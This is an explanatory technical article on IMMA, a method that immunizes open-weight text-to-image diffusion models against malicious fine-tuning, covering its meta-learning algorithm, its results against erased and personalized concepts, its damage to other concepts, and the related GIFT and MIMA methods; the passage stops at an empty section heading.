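# IMMA: Immunizing Text-to-Image Models Against Malicious Fine-Tuning

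## Harmful fine-tuning of open image models and where a defense can act

IMMA, short for "Immunizing text-to-image Models against Malicious Adaptation", alters the weights of an image generator before its release so that anyone who later trains it on a chosen harmful subject gets poor results. Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond A. Yeh, computer scientists at Purdue University, posted their paper *IMMA* in November 2023 and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. The method is meant for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Fine-tuning, or adaptation, means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. *IMMA* calls this "malicious adaptation" when the purpose is harmful or unauthorized content. The target concept is whatever the defender wants to keep out of the model, whether a style, an object, a person or a kind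 of content.

### How a diffusion model learns, and how little it takes to teach it more

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the developer takes a captioned image, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network predict that noise from the spoiled image and the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts to be noise at each step, with the user's prompt steering the predictions. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model in Zheng and Yeh's experiments, works on a compressed version of the image that a decoder later turns back into pixels, but the principle is the same. The training loss is

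$$L(x, c; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)} \left[ w_t \, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $c$ is the concept embedding (the list of numbers a text encoder produces from the caption), and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and identity covariance $I$. The time step $t$, a random whole number between 0 and $T$, sets how much noise the noisy image $x_t$ contains. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise. The error is the squared distance between the predicted and true noise, $w_t$ weights the errors at different time steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random choices of $t$ and $\epsilon$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $L$ small.

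Fine-tuning minimizes essentially the same loss as pre-training, but on a few new images. Zheng and Yeh consider three popular fine-tuning methods, which differ mainly in which parameters they train.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it for language models. To adjust a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$, the user adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 4$, the user trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the original model. The trained matrices fit in a small file that people can share separately from the model. For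 GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes more of the network. It takes three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, and labels each one "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string with almost no prior meaning for the model. It then fine-tunes the model until the string produces that dog. Updating all of the model's layers gave the best likenesses, but doing so on five pictures can make every dog look like this one. To counter this, a second loss term keeps training the model on images of ordinary dogs that it generated before fine-tuning. The process took about five minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip.

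Textual Inversion leaves the network unchanged. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) adds a new word and learns only its embedding vector, by minimizing the diffusion loss on three to five images with captions such as "A photo of" followed by the word. The likeness tends to be looser than with DreamBooth. In a user study by Ruiz and colleagues, participants preferred DreamBooth for subject fidelity 68% of the time and Textual Inversion 22% of the time.

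This variety makes it harder to protect a model by changing its weights. One attacker may overwrite all the weights, another may add a small correction alongside them, and a third may leave them as released and search for an input that better produces the desired images.

### What people use it for

According to Zheng and Yeh, the harms that fine-tuning had already caused by 2023 include sexual content, copies of artists' work made without consent, and duplicated images of celebrities. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe an early case in which a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away. They report that this kind of mimicry needs as few as 20 artworks and an average of 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. In their survey of roughly 1,200 people, most of them professional artists, 97% expected AI mimicry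 to reduce some artists' job security.

Models fine-tuned to depict real people are now the better-measured problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected public records from Civitai, a site where users share fine-tuned image models. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% of them were also tagged "LoRA". The researchers then hand-labeled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer model family, from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 were built to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Some Civitai models were trained on as few as 20 images, and according to one tutorial, users could get results in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

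Hawkins and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to generate any images, so their study relies on names, tags and descriptions. It cannot show how many sexual images these models produced, and it misses any models that people trained and shared privately. The data end in December 2024, when users were adding almost 2,400 such models a month. It matters a good deal for the defenses below that the subjects included people who were not famous, such as an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

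### Licenses, filters and protected images

Stable Diffusion's license has users agree not to use the model for "the purpose of harming others". Zheng and Yeh think this has no real force because users can disregard it. Enforcement falls to the developer, and *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) explains why it is hard in practice. The developer has to find the offender, who may live in a country that does not enforce such terms, and many developers lack the resources to look.

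A safety filter does not depend on the user's good intentions in the same way, but it works only if the user leaves it in place. It is separate code, written by the developer, that scans each finished image. Stable Diffusion's filter replaces offensive images with blank ones. This can work well on a hosted service, but users of an open-weight model also have the filter's code and can disable it by deleting a few lines. Henderson and colleagues cite a Reddit tutorial that claimed this takes five seconds.

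Image-side protection spoils the attacker's training data. Artists run Glaze on each picture before posting it, and the program makes changes that people can barely see but that shift the picture toward another style in the model's internal representation. A model that trains on enough of these "cloaked" pictures learns the wrong style. In tests by Shan and colleagues, 93% of surveyed artists rated the protection successful, and 87% still did when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work.

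It is less certain whether the changes survive ordinary handling of the image. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combines two kinds of disturbance to cover DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and direct editing of an existing picture, because earlier protections tended to work against one fine-tuning method and fail against another. Liang and Wu tested it on Van Gogh paintings using a precision score, which is high when the generated images resemble the originals. After DreamBooth training, the score was 0.88 for unprotected paintings and 0.10 for paintings protected with Mist's default setting. Cropping 64 pixels from each edge of the protected paintings and resizing them raised the score to 0.72. The same setting held up better against Textual Inversion, where cropping and resizing raised the score from 0.22 to 0.44.

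Zheng and Yeh mainly object that the work falls on artists, each of whom must find the tool and run it before the picture goes online. The tool also seems unlikely to protect the people in the Oxford study, because somebody else often takes and posts their photographs.

### Why erasing a concept does not keep it out

Concept erasure moves the burden to the model's developer, who edits the weights so that the model no longer produces a given concept when a prompt asks for it. There is no filter to delete. Zheng and Yeh build on Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, a 2023 method that needs no new images, only the concept's name. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a recent paper on erasure in newer image models, gives the noise prediction that the second copy learns to imitate. If $\epsilon^*_c$ is the frozen copy's prediction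 for a prompt that names the concept $c$, and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ is its prediction for an empty prompt, the target is

$$\epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta \, (\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing)$$

The term in brackets is how the concept $c$ changes the original model's prediction, compared with an empty prompt. ESD subtracts this change, scaled by $\eta$, so a prompt for the concept pushes the image away from it. One variant edits only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the image, and suits concepts such as an artist's style. The other edits the remaining layers and aims to remove a concept whatever the prompt. Neither has a term for neighboring concepts, and *CRCE* (2025) aims to fix this limitation.

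The more serious weakness appears when someone fine-tunes the erased model. Zheng and Yeh found that LoRA could restore an erased concept within a few epochs (passes through the training images), which they gave as their reason for trying to immunize erased models. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when nobody intends it.

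Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on a random selection of other celebrities. When prompted for the erased celebrities, the model produced images in which an automatic face classifier recognized them 14% of the time after erasure with ESD, and 95% of the time after the harmless fine-tuning. For three erased objects (automobiles, ships and birds), the figure rose from 19% to 99%. The researchers call this "concept resurgence". The fine-tuning images were of the same general kind as the erased concepts, so the experiment does not show that training on landscapes would revive a face. But it is not unusual for a hobbyist to fine-tune a model on one set of faces.

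The size of the effect depends on the concept and on how the developer erased it. Fictional characters returned less readily, with Iron Man going from 0% to 10% after ESD. Unified Concept Editing computes its change to the cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, and under this method the celebrities barely returned, going from 0.1% to 0.4%. Violent and otherwise unsafe content also changed little, from 65% before fine-tuning to 67% after, because the method had left most of it in the model to begin with.

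To explain this resurgence, the same researchers analyzed a simplified linear diffusion model. In that model, some resurgence is unavoidable whenever fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that overlap at all with those that erasure suppressed. This suggests that erasure often blocks access to a concept while leaving much of the information about it in the weights. I don't expect a filter or license to fix this, since everyone who downloads the weights also gets that information.

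### Turning meta-learning around

As with erasure, whoever releases the model immunizes it by changing its weights. But immunization is judged by what the model generates after someone else has fine-tuned it, rather than by what it generates at release.

The approach requires the releaser to know the target concept in advance and have pictures of it, which is feasible for a famous painter but much less so for an Instagram user with a few thousand followers. Henderson and colleagues also note that a malicious user can get around access controls by turning to an equally capable unprotected model. The same applies here, since every copy of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded is such a model.

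The technical idea comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models so that they learn well later on. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known version, MAML. Ordinary training looks for weights that do well on a task now. MAML looks for weights that will do well after a small amount of further training. For each practice task $\mathcal{T}_i$ with loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}$, it takes a trial step of fine-tuning,

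$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and $\alpha$ the step size. It then measures the loss at $\theta_i'$, after the step, and adjusts the starting point $\theta$ to make the sum of those later losses as small as possible. Repeated over many tasks, this yields a model that is, in the words of Finn and colleagues, "easy to fine-tune".

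Zheng and Yeh want a model that is hard to fine-tune on one concept but not on others. They keep the trial run of fine-tuning but reverse its goal, adjusting the starting weights so that the loss on the target concept stays high after the attacker's training. A year earlier, Henderson and colleagues tried a similar reversal, which they called "self-destructing models", on a small language model that read professional biographies. Fine-tuning that model to identify a person's gender worked about as poorly as starting from random weights, but the model could still classify professions.

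## How IMMA trains a poor starting point for fine-tuning

Zheng and Yeh write their reversal of MAML as a bi-level program, an optimization problem that contains a second one, whose solution the first depends on:

$$\max_{\theta \in S} \; L_{\mathcal{A}}(x'_{\mathcal{I}}, c'; \theta, \phi^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^\star = \arg\min_{\phi} \; L_{\mathcal{A}}(x'_{\mathcal{A}}, c'; \theta, \phi)$$

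In the second half, the inner problem, the attacker takes the released weights $\theta$ as given and fine-tunes with a method $\mathcal{A}$ on pictures $x'_{\mathcal{A}}$ of the target concept $c'$. The parameters $\phi$ that minimize the method's loss $L_{\mathcal{A}}$ are $\phi^\star$. In the first half, the outer problem, the defender tries to maximize the same loss, measured at $\phi^\star$ on a separate draw of pictures $x'_{\mathcal{I}}$, and can change only $\theta$. A solution is a set of weights from which even the best fine-tuning gives poor pictures of the target.

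The contents of $\phi$ depend on the fine-tuning method. LoRA trains a pair of thin matrices added beside the weights, and Textual Inversion trains the embedding of the new word. Neither exists in the model at release. DreamBooth trains weights that are already in the model, so its $\phi$ is part of $\theta$. Zheng and Yeh call this overlap $U$, which is empty for the other two methods. $S$ is the part of $\theta$ that the defender trains. Since both $\phi$ and the loss depend on the method, the defender has to choose a method to simulate before starting.

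The program has no term for concepts other than the target, so a model that has become bad at everything would satisfy it as well as one that has become bad only at the target. Any selectivity has to come from the choice of $S$, the training pictures, and the way the defender approximates the solution. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) later used the inner problem to preserve the model's performance on safe images instead.

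### One round of training

To solve the inner problem exactly, the defender would have to fine-tune the model fully after every small change to $\theta$, which Zheng and Yeh judged to take far too much computation. Their algorithm starts from the original weights and initializes $\phi$ as the fine-tuning method would. The defender then repeats the following steps, where $i$ counts the rounds.

1. Draw two batches of target pictures independently, $x'_{\mathcal{A}}$ for the simulated attacker and $x'_{\mathcal{I}}$ for the defender.
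2. Start $\phi$ from $\phi^{i-1}$, its value at the end of the previous round.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers the attacker's loss, with $\beta$ as the step size:
$$\phi^i = \phi^{i-1} - \beta \, \nabla_\phi L_{\mathcal{A}}(x'_{\mathcal{A}}, c'; \theta^{i-1}, \phi^{i-1})$$
4. Wherever $\phi$ and $\theta$ overlap, overwrite the old values in $\theta^{i-1}$ with the new ones from $\phi^i$.
5. Take one gradient step in the opposite direction, changing only the weights in $S$ so as to raise the loss on the second batch, with $\alpha$ as the step size:
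$$\theta^i_S = \theta^{i-1}_S + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal{A}}(x'_{\mathcal{I}}, c'; \theta^{i-1}, \phi^i)$$

After the last round, $\theta$ is the immunized model.

The second batch makes step 5 a better measure of whether the simulated attacker has learned the concept. If the defender reused the first batch, the loss could be low only because the attacker had just trained on those pictures.

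Step 2 departs from the program by carrying $\phi$ over from one round to the next. In theory, the defender should reset $\phi$ every round, because a real attacker starts afresh from the released weights. But a simulated attacker that restarted each round and took only one gradient step would learn very little, so the defender would be training against a weak attack. Carrying $\phi$ over lets the attacker's training accumulate. Zheng and Yeh found that this made the inner problem converge faster, and they suspect this is because $\theta$ barely changes between rounds. The simulation still differs from a real attack because the defender changes $\theta$ after each attacker step, whereas a real attacker takes many steps without the defender intervening.

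Of the three fine-tuning methods, step 4 matters only for DreamBooth. The defender could instead keep $\phi$ and $\theta$ as separate copies, so that step 5 would start from weights that the simulated fine-tuning had not changed. Zheng and Yeh tried both versions and found that overwriting worked better. With overwriting, each round first moves the weights a little toward the target concept and then pushes them away from it.

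Step 5 contains a further approximation. As written, it holds $\phi^i$ fixed while computing the gradient for $\theta$, so the update uses the result of the simulated attack but ignores how a change in $\theta$ would have altered that result. MAML includes this effect by differentiating through its trial step. In practice, Zheng and Yeh make IMMA's update with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter according to its recent gradients.

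### Why only the cross-attention layers, and what it costs

Zheng and Yeh put only the cross-attention layers in $S$. Their stated intuition is that a layer that mixes the target concept with the image is a good place to interfere with learning that concept.

Work on fine-tuning gives some evidence for altering the cross-attention layers. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) fine-tuned all of a diffusion model's weights on a new concept and measured how much each type of layer changed. The cross-attention layers changed much more than the rest on average, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Altering these layers also makes sense as a defense against Textual Inversion, because in Stable Diffusion a new word can affect the picture only through cross-attention. A change to those layers therefore changes what every possible embedding does.

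That measurement shows where ordinary fine-tuning changes an unprotected model, but an attacker doesn't necessarily have to change the same parts. Someone who trains the whole network can still change the other 95% of the parameters and also change the cross-attention layers back.

IMMA takes little computation. To immunize a model against relearning one concept with LoRA, Zheng and Yeh ran 1,000 steps with a batch size of one image, which took 6 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia A30 GPU. They describe this as comparable to the resources needed for the fine-tuning itself. For each fine-tuning method, they used the same settings on every dataset, so a defender might not have to retune them for each new concept. To cover several concepts, they ran the procedure once for each, in sequence. At 6 minutes each, 100 concepts would take about ten hours, which is very little computation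 compared with training an image model.

### A one-number illustration

A model with a single weight can illustrate what the rounds do. The example uses invented numbers and treats $\theta$ and $\phi$ as one shared number, so each simulated attack starts from the current $\theta$. Let the loss on the target concept be $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which has gradient $\theta$. The attacker wants to bring $\theta$ to zero, where the loss is smallest, and the defender wants to keep it away from zero.

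Suppose the model starts at $\theta = 1$, with an inner step size of 0.1 and an outer step size of 0.5. The simulated attacker moves to $1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$. The defender computes the gradient at that point and moves the other way, to $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.35$. Every round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.35. The last column of the table gives the number of steps that a real attacker, also using a step size of 0.1, would need to bring $\theta$ down to 0.9 or below.

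| Round | $\theta$ after the simulated attack | $\theta$ after the defender's step | Steps a real attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.82 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 3.32 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 4.48 | 16 |

After five rounds, the attacker needs sixteen steps instead of one. The attacker still gets close enough eventually, because each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance regardless of the starting point. The delay also depends on the attacker's settings. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the attacker gets from 4.48 to below 0.9 in three steps.

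A real network has hundreds of millions of weights and a far less regular loss, so an attacker's training might stall altogether, or might quickly relearn the concept by a route the defender never simulated. The example can't show which would happen. All of its delay comes from distance, while *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bullins and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty through the shape of the loss, which can make gradient descent converge slowly. The example also has only one concept, so it can't show whether other concepts are damaged.

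### What happens without each part

The last of these gaps matters for Zheng and Yeh's first ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether it was needed. They removed the inner problem and just maximized the loss on the target concept. In the one-number example, this would look like an improvement. Without the simulated attacker pulling it back, $\theta$ would grow by half each round and reach 7.59 after five, and a real attacker would need 21 steps instead of 16.

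Zheng and Yeh tested direct maximization on the actual model by immunizing it against a particular wooden pot, then using DreamBooth to teach it an unrelated purse. The resulting images were poor, whereas the model immunized with the full method could still learn the purse. They conclude that direct maximization "ruins the immunized model". This is probably because the denoising loss has no upper limit, and the easiest way to keep raising it on pictures of a pot may be to make the network worse at denoising any picture. In the full method, the simulated attacker undoes part of this damage in every round.

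The other two ablations concern the shortcuts. Zheng and Yeh immunized a model against a particular car, fine-tuned it on that car with DreamBooth for 100 epochs, and tracked how closely its images resembled the real car. They measured resemblance with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers that can be compared. The fine-tuned model learned the car when they reset $\phi$ in every round instead of carrying it over, and also when they carried it over but left out the overwriting step. With both steps in place, the model's images stayed less similar to the car.

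The carry-over therefore does more than save computing time, at least in this case. An attacker who restarts every round and takes a single step seems too weak for the defender to learn much from. But Zheng and Yeh show each ablation on only one example and only with DreamBooth. They also judged direct maximization by how well the model learned a different concept, and the two shortcuts by how well it learned the target. The published results therefore don't show whether direct maximization would have kept the model from learning the wooden pot, or whether a model trained without the overwriting step could still have learned the purse.

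### Two uses before release

The first use is to make concept erasure last. The developer erases a concept, immunizes the erased model against relearning it, and only then publishes the weights. Zheng and Yeh write the goal as

$$p\big(\tilde{x} \mid c'; \, \mathcal{A}[\mathcal{I}(\theta^p_{-c'})]\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for all } \tilde{x} \sim p(x \mid c'; \theta^p)$$

Here $\theta^p$ are the original weights, and $\theta^p_{-c'}$ are the weights after the developer has erased the concept $c'$. $\mathcal{I}$ then immunizes those weights, and finally $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's fine-tuning. The images $\tilde{x}$ are those that the original model would have produced for the concept. After erasure, immunization, and fine-tuning, the model should have almost no chance of producing them.

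This use is convenient for the developer because the original model can generate the training images. For each artistic style or object, Zheng and Yeh generated 20 images with Stable Diffusion before erasing the concept, then used them to immunize the erased model. They generated 20 different images to simulate misuse. A developer could do the same for any concept the model already draws well, without collecting an artist's work.

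The second use is against personalization, in which someone uses DreamBooth, Textual Inversion or a LoRA version of DreamBooth to teach the model a specific object or person that it has never depicted. The developer immunizes the ordinary model because there is nothing to erase first. The model also can't generate the training pictures because it hasn't learned the subject, so Zheng and Yeh used four to six photographs of each object.

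The developer also can't know which new word an attacker will choose for the subject. If immunization only broke the link between the photographs and one word, the attacker could get around it by picking another. Zheng and Yeh therefore used one new word while immunizing the model and a different one while attacking it. The protection can carry over only if the altered weights make the subject itself hard to learn, whatever the attacker calls it.

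## What IMMA blocks and what it damages

To measure protection, Zheng and Yeh fine-tune two models on the target concept in the same way, one with IMMA and one without. They then compare how closely each model's pictures resemble reference images of the target. The similarity gap ratio, or SGR, is the share of this resemblance that immunization removes:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{M(x_r, x_A) - M(x_r, x_I)}{M(x_r, x_A)}$$

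Here $M$ is an image similarity score and $x_r$ are the reference images. After fine-tuning, the model without IMMA generates $x_A$, and the model with IMMA generates $x_I$. If the unprotected model's images score 0.50 and the immunized model's score 0.35, SGR is (0.50 − 0.35) / 0.50, or 30%. Zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative value means the immunized model learned the concept better.

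Zheng and Yeh use three similarity scores. LPIPS compares visual detail as a neural network represents it, and they subtract it from one so that higher means more alike. The other two are CLIP, the model from their ablations, and DINO, a network trained on images without captions. Percentages from different scores are hard to compare, because CLIP gives fairly high scores even to poor likenesses. In the plots in a follow-up paper, *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024), CLIP scores mostly lay between 0.6 and 0.95, while DINO scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8. A drop in CLIP from 0.85 to 0.70 is therefore large, but it gives an SGR of only 18%.

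### Relearning erased objects, styles and nudity

The original experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4. Zheng and Yeh erased one concept at a time with ESD, choosing from eight artists and ten object classes. The same original model generated the 20 images for immunization and the 20 for the LoRA attack, so the simulated attacker and the test attacker trained on very similar pictures.

The clearest results are for objects, because an image classifier can check whether the object appears. Zheng and Yeh generated 500 images for each test. On average, the classifier recognized the target object in 1.3% of images after erasure. After three epochs of LoRA, this rose to 45.5% without IMMA and 2.2% with it. The table shows some of the ten classes, with the accuracy on the nine other objects before and after immunization.

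| Erased object | Target after LoRA, no IMMA (%) | Target after LoRA, with IMMA (%) | Other objects before IMMA (%) | Other objects after IMMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| French horn | 80.2 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Garbage truck | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Cassette player | 2.0 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 46.4 |
| Average of all ten | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

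The cassette player result is weak evidence for IMMA, since LoRA hardly restored the object even without protection. The French horn result shows that a small SGR can accompany a large practical effect, at least for objects. Its SGR was only 7% with LPIPS and 8% with CLIP, yet the classifier almost never recognized a horn in the immunized model's pictures.

For artistic styles, Zheng and Yeh had no such classifier and relied on SGR. The rows of their table average 23.8% with LPIPS, 5.9% with CLIP and 24.1% with DINO, but the paper's text gives slightly lower averages of 21.84%, 5.5% and 23.35%. Protection varied between artists. With DINO, SGR was 39.6% for Thomas Kinkade and 15.0% for Kelly McKernan. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these artists under the original fine-tuning setup and found broadly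 similar protection, with an SGR of 18% to 24% averaged over the three scores. They found much less protection when they changed the attack.

In the nudity experiment, Stable Diffusion generated 4,703 images from prompts known to produce unsafe content, and an automatic detector found nudity in 351 of them. Zheng and Yeh erased nudity from the model, immunized it with 50 of these images, fine-tuned it with LoRA on 50 others, and tested it on the remaining 251 prompts. Without IMMA, the fine-tuned model produced 40% as many detections as the original Stable Diffusion, compared with 20% with IMMA. Since the attack was only partly successful even without IMMA, the experiment doesn't show how well IMMA would work against a fully successful one.

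### Blocking new objects and people

For personalization, Zheng and Yeh immunized the ordinary model against ten specific objects and places, including a car, a purse and a castle. They then tried to teach the model each one with three fine-tuning methods and asked for a picture of that object or place on a beach.

| Fine-tuning method | Average SGR, CLIP (%) | Average SGR, DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
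| Textual Inversion | 9.05 | 36.55 |
| DreamBooth | 2.27 | 11.97 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 6.62 | 27.74 |

IMMA protected least against DreamBooth. This is plausible, since DreamBooth can retrain the whole network, including the layers that IMMA altered. Under DreamBooth, SGR was negative for two subjects, a chair (−8.6% with CLIP and −14.7% with DINO) and a lighthouse (−1.2% and −7.4%). Zheng and Yeh explain that DreamBooth failed to learn either subject even without IMMA. If so, immunization had little likeness to remove, and these values are weak evidence about IMMA. Without the two subjects, the DreamBooth averages rise to 4.1% and 17.7%, which are still the lowest of the three methods.

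Zheng and Yeh also ran a user study with 30 people. Each participant saw four reference images and two generated ones, one from a model with IMMA and one from a model without it, and chose the better match. All 30 chose the image from the unprotected model, for both artistic styles and personal objects. The question combined quality with likeness, so people may have rejected some images for being badly made rather than for showing the wrong thing. Either failure may be enough to stop an attacker, but a model that makes bad pictures of everything would also do well in this study.

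There is less evidence about people's faces, which matter most for the deepfake models on Civitai. Zheng and Yeh show examples in which DreamBooth with LoRA no longer reproduces a person's face after immunization, but they give no success rate.

Zheng and Yeh also compared IMMA with Mist, which protects the images instead of the model. Both stopped Textual Inversion in the published examples, but Mist's protection disappeared after JPEG compression. IMMA's held because they had included compressed images in its training. Mist was also less consistent across subjects. It reduced the likeness for a purse and glasses but failed for a car, and most of the 30 participants preferred the unprotected result for only seven of the ten subjects. Mist also failed against DreamBooth, although Liang and Wu had found that it worked well there on Van Gogh paintings. The comparison favors IMMA for someone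 releasing a model, but an artist can use Mist without a developer's cooperation.

### The cost to everything else

IMMA made the erased models worse at drawing objects it was not meant to block. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. The model immunized against garbage trucks suffered most, with accuracy on the other classes falling from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation, describing it as a trade of roughly 43 percentage points on the target for 20 on everything else. For a developer who wants people to use the model, that is a very large loss in exchange for blocking one object.

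An immunized model should also remain easy to fine-tune on other concepts. To measure this, Zheng and Yeh introduced the relative similarity gap ratio, or RSGR:

$$\text{RSGR} = \frac{M(x_A^o, x_I^o) - M(x_A, x_I)}{M(x_A^o, x_I^o)}$$

The superscript $o$ marks images of other concepts, again after fine-tuning. RSGR compares the unprotected model's images directly with the immunized model's, without the reference images that SGR uses. It is positive when immunization changes the target more than the other concepts. RSGR was positive for every subject and fine-tuning method. The averages for the three methods ranged from 9% to 14% with CLIP and from 28% to 47% with DINO.

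Zheng and Yeh conclude that IMMA does not hurt the model's ability to learn other concepts, but RSGR can't establish this. RSGR is 33% if the similarity is 0.90 for other concepts and 0.60 for the target. It is also 33% if the similarities are 0.60 and 0.40, where immunization changes the other concepts as much as it changed the target in the first case.

Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA considerably damaged models' ability to learn safe concepts. In one example, they immunized Stable Diffusion v1.5 against learning a toy tortoise, then used DreamBooth to teach it a bass guitar. It produced much worse guitars than a model without IMMA. Across 26 objects, models with IMMA generally scored much lower on safe concepts. When the researchers immunized a model against explicit images, IMMA prevented it from relearning them but also made it harder for the model to learn anything else.

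In their own method, GIFT, the inner problem trains the model on safe images instead of simulating an attacker. For each target object, these were 500 generated pictures of ordinary objects in the same category. The outer step then changes the cross-attention layers to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}} = -\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_m, c_m, t) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\right] + \beta \sum_j \text{MSE}\left(z_m^{(j)}, \epsilon_m^{(j)}\right)$$

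Here $x_m$ and $c_m$ are the harmful images and concept. The first term is the usual denoising loss with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes the model worse at the concept. In the second term, $z_m^{(j)}$ is the output of layer $j$ for a harmful image, $\epsilon_m^{(j)}$ is random noise with the same mean and variance, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. $\beta$ weights this term. Abdalla and colleagues include it because a model can generate bad pictures of a concept while its inner layers still hold enough information to relearn it.

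GIFT models stayed close to the unprotected model on safe concepts, but they protected less than IMMA did. On harmful objects, they generally scored between the unprotected model and IMMA. A model with only ESD relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 fine-tuning steps, whereas the IMMA model kept producing noise. GIFT blocked the style until about step 600, when the model began to produce images close to its training pictures. It still failed to paint a cat in that style when asked, so it might satisfy only an attacker who wants copies of existing paintings.

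The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and much of it is graphs and sample images. But it agrees with the accuracy losses that Zheng and Yeh reported themselves. Abdalla and colleagues warn that GIFT may still damage safe concepts that look similar to the harmful one, and they immunized each model against only one concept.

### Immunizing against several concepts

A developer would probably want to block more than one artist or object. Repeating IMMA for each concept takes little compute, but the damage to other concepts builds up. When Zheng and Yeh applied it to a car, a castle and a guitar in turn, the model's pictures of other concepts drifted further from the unprotected model's with each round.

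Their alternative, MIMA (Multi-concept Immunization against Malicious Adaptation), handles all the concepts in the same round. It makes a temporary copy of the model for each concept and fine-tunes each copy for one step. It then merges the copies into a single model, measures the loss on every target concept, and changes the original weights to raise the total loss. MIMA also calculates how changing the original weights would affect the simulated fine-tuning and merging, which IMMA ignores.

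For most weights, merging means taking the average of the copies. For the parts of the cross-attention layers that read the text, MIMA instead solves

$$\varphi^\star = \arg\min_\varphi \lVert C_{\text{reg}}\varphi - C_{\text{reg}}W^p \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\varphi = O^\star$$

The constraint requires the merged weights $\varphi$ to produce the same outputs, $O^\star$, for the target concepts in $C$ as each concept's own copy does. Among the weights that meet this constraint, MIMA picks those whose outputs for a set of ordinary concepts, $C_{\text{reg}}$, are closest to those of the original weights $W^p$. The subscript $F$ means that the squared differences are summed over all entries of the matrix.

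Zheng and Yeh also tested MIMA on groups of two or three concepts erased with Unified Concept Editing instead of ESD. For three groups of three objects, LoRA restored accuracy on the erased objects to 39.0% without immunization and 1.42% with MIMA. MIMA also lowered accuracy on other objects from 81.7% to 77.1%. Immunizing on the pooled training images of all the concepts kept accuracy on other objects higher, at 83.9%, but let accuracy on the erased objects recover to 15.6%.

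The loss of about 5 points is far smaller than the 21 points under IMMA. But the two experiments used different erasure methods and different groups of objects, so MIMA may not account for the whole difference. Zheng and Yeh also ran each experiment only once, and three concepts are far fewer than the thousands of people that models on Civitai depict.

MIMA's protection was weaker on new objects. Its SGR, averaged over four fine-tuning methods and ten groups of concepts, was about 6% with CLIP and 20% with DINO.

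### When selective protection is possible

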